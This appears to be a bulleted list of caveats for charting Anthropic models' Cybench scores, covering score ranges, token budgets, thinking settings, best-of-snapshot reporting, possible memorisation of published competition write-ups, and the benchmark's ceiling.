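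- The ranges are limits under stated assumptions, not confidence intervals. The middle of a range is no more likely than the ends. The ranges before September 2025 also assume that the grader never rejected all of a model's correct answers to a task.
- Anthropic gives no token limit in the Cybench results used here, so larger budgets may account for part of the gain.
- The reasoning setting may have changed. Anthropic tested its best snapshots of Opus 4.5 both with and without extended thinking, and the Cybench section of that card doesn't specify which produced the score.
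- Some scores may be the best of several snapshots, a practice that Anthropic describes in the card for Opus 4.5.
- Newer models may have seen the solutions. The competitions took place between 2022 and 2024 and their organisers published detailed write-ups, while Opus 4.6's training data includes public internet text up to May 2025. Some of the rise could therefore come from memory instead of hacking skill, and no adjustment to the protocol would remove it.
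- Princeton's 17.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an outside result from a different set-up. It can appear on the chart as a separate point, but no line should connect it to Anthropic's scores.
- Any fitted trend should end at Opus 4.6 at the latest. The flat line after it marks the limit of the test.
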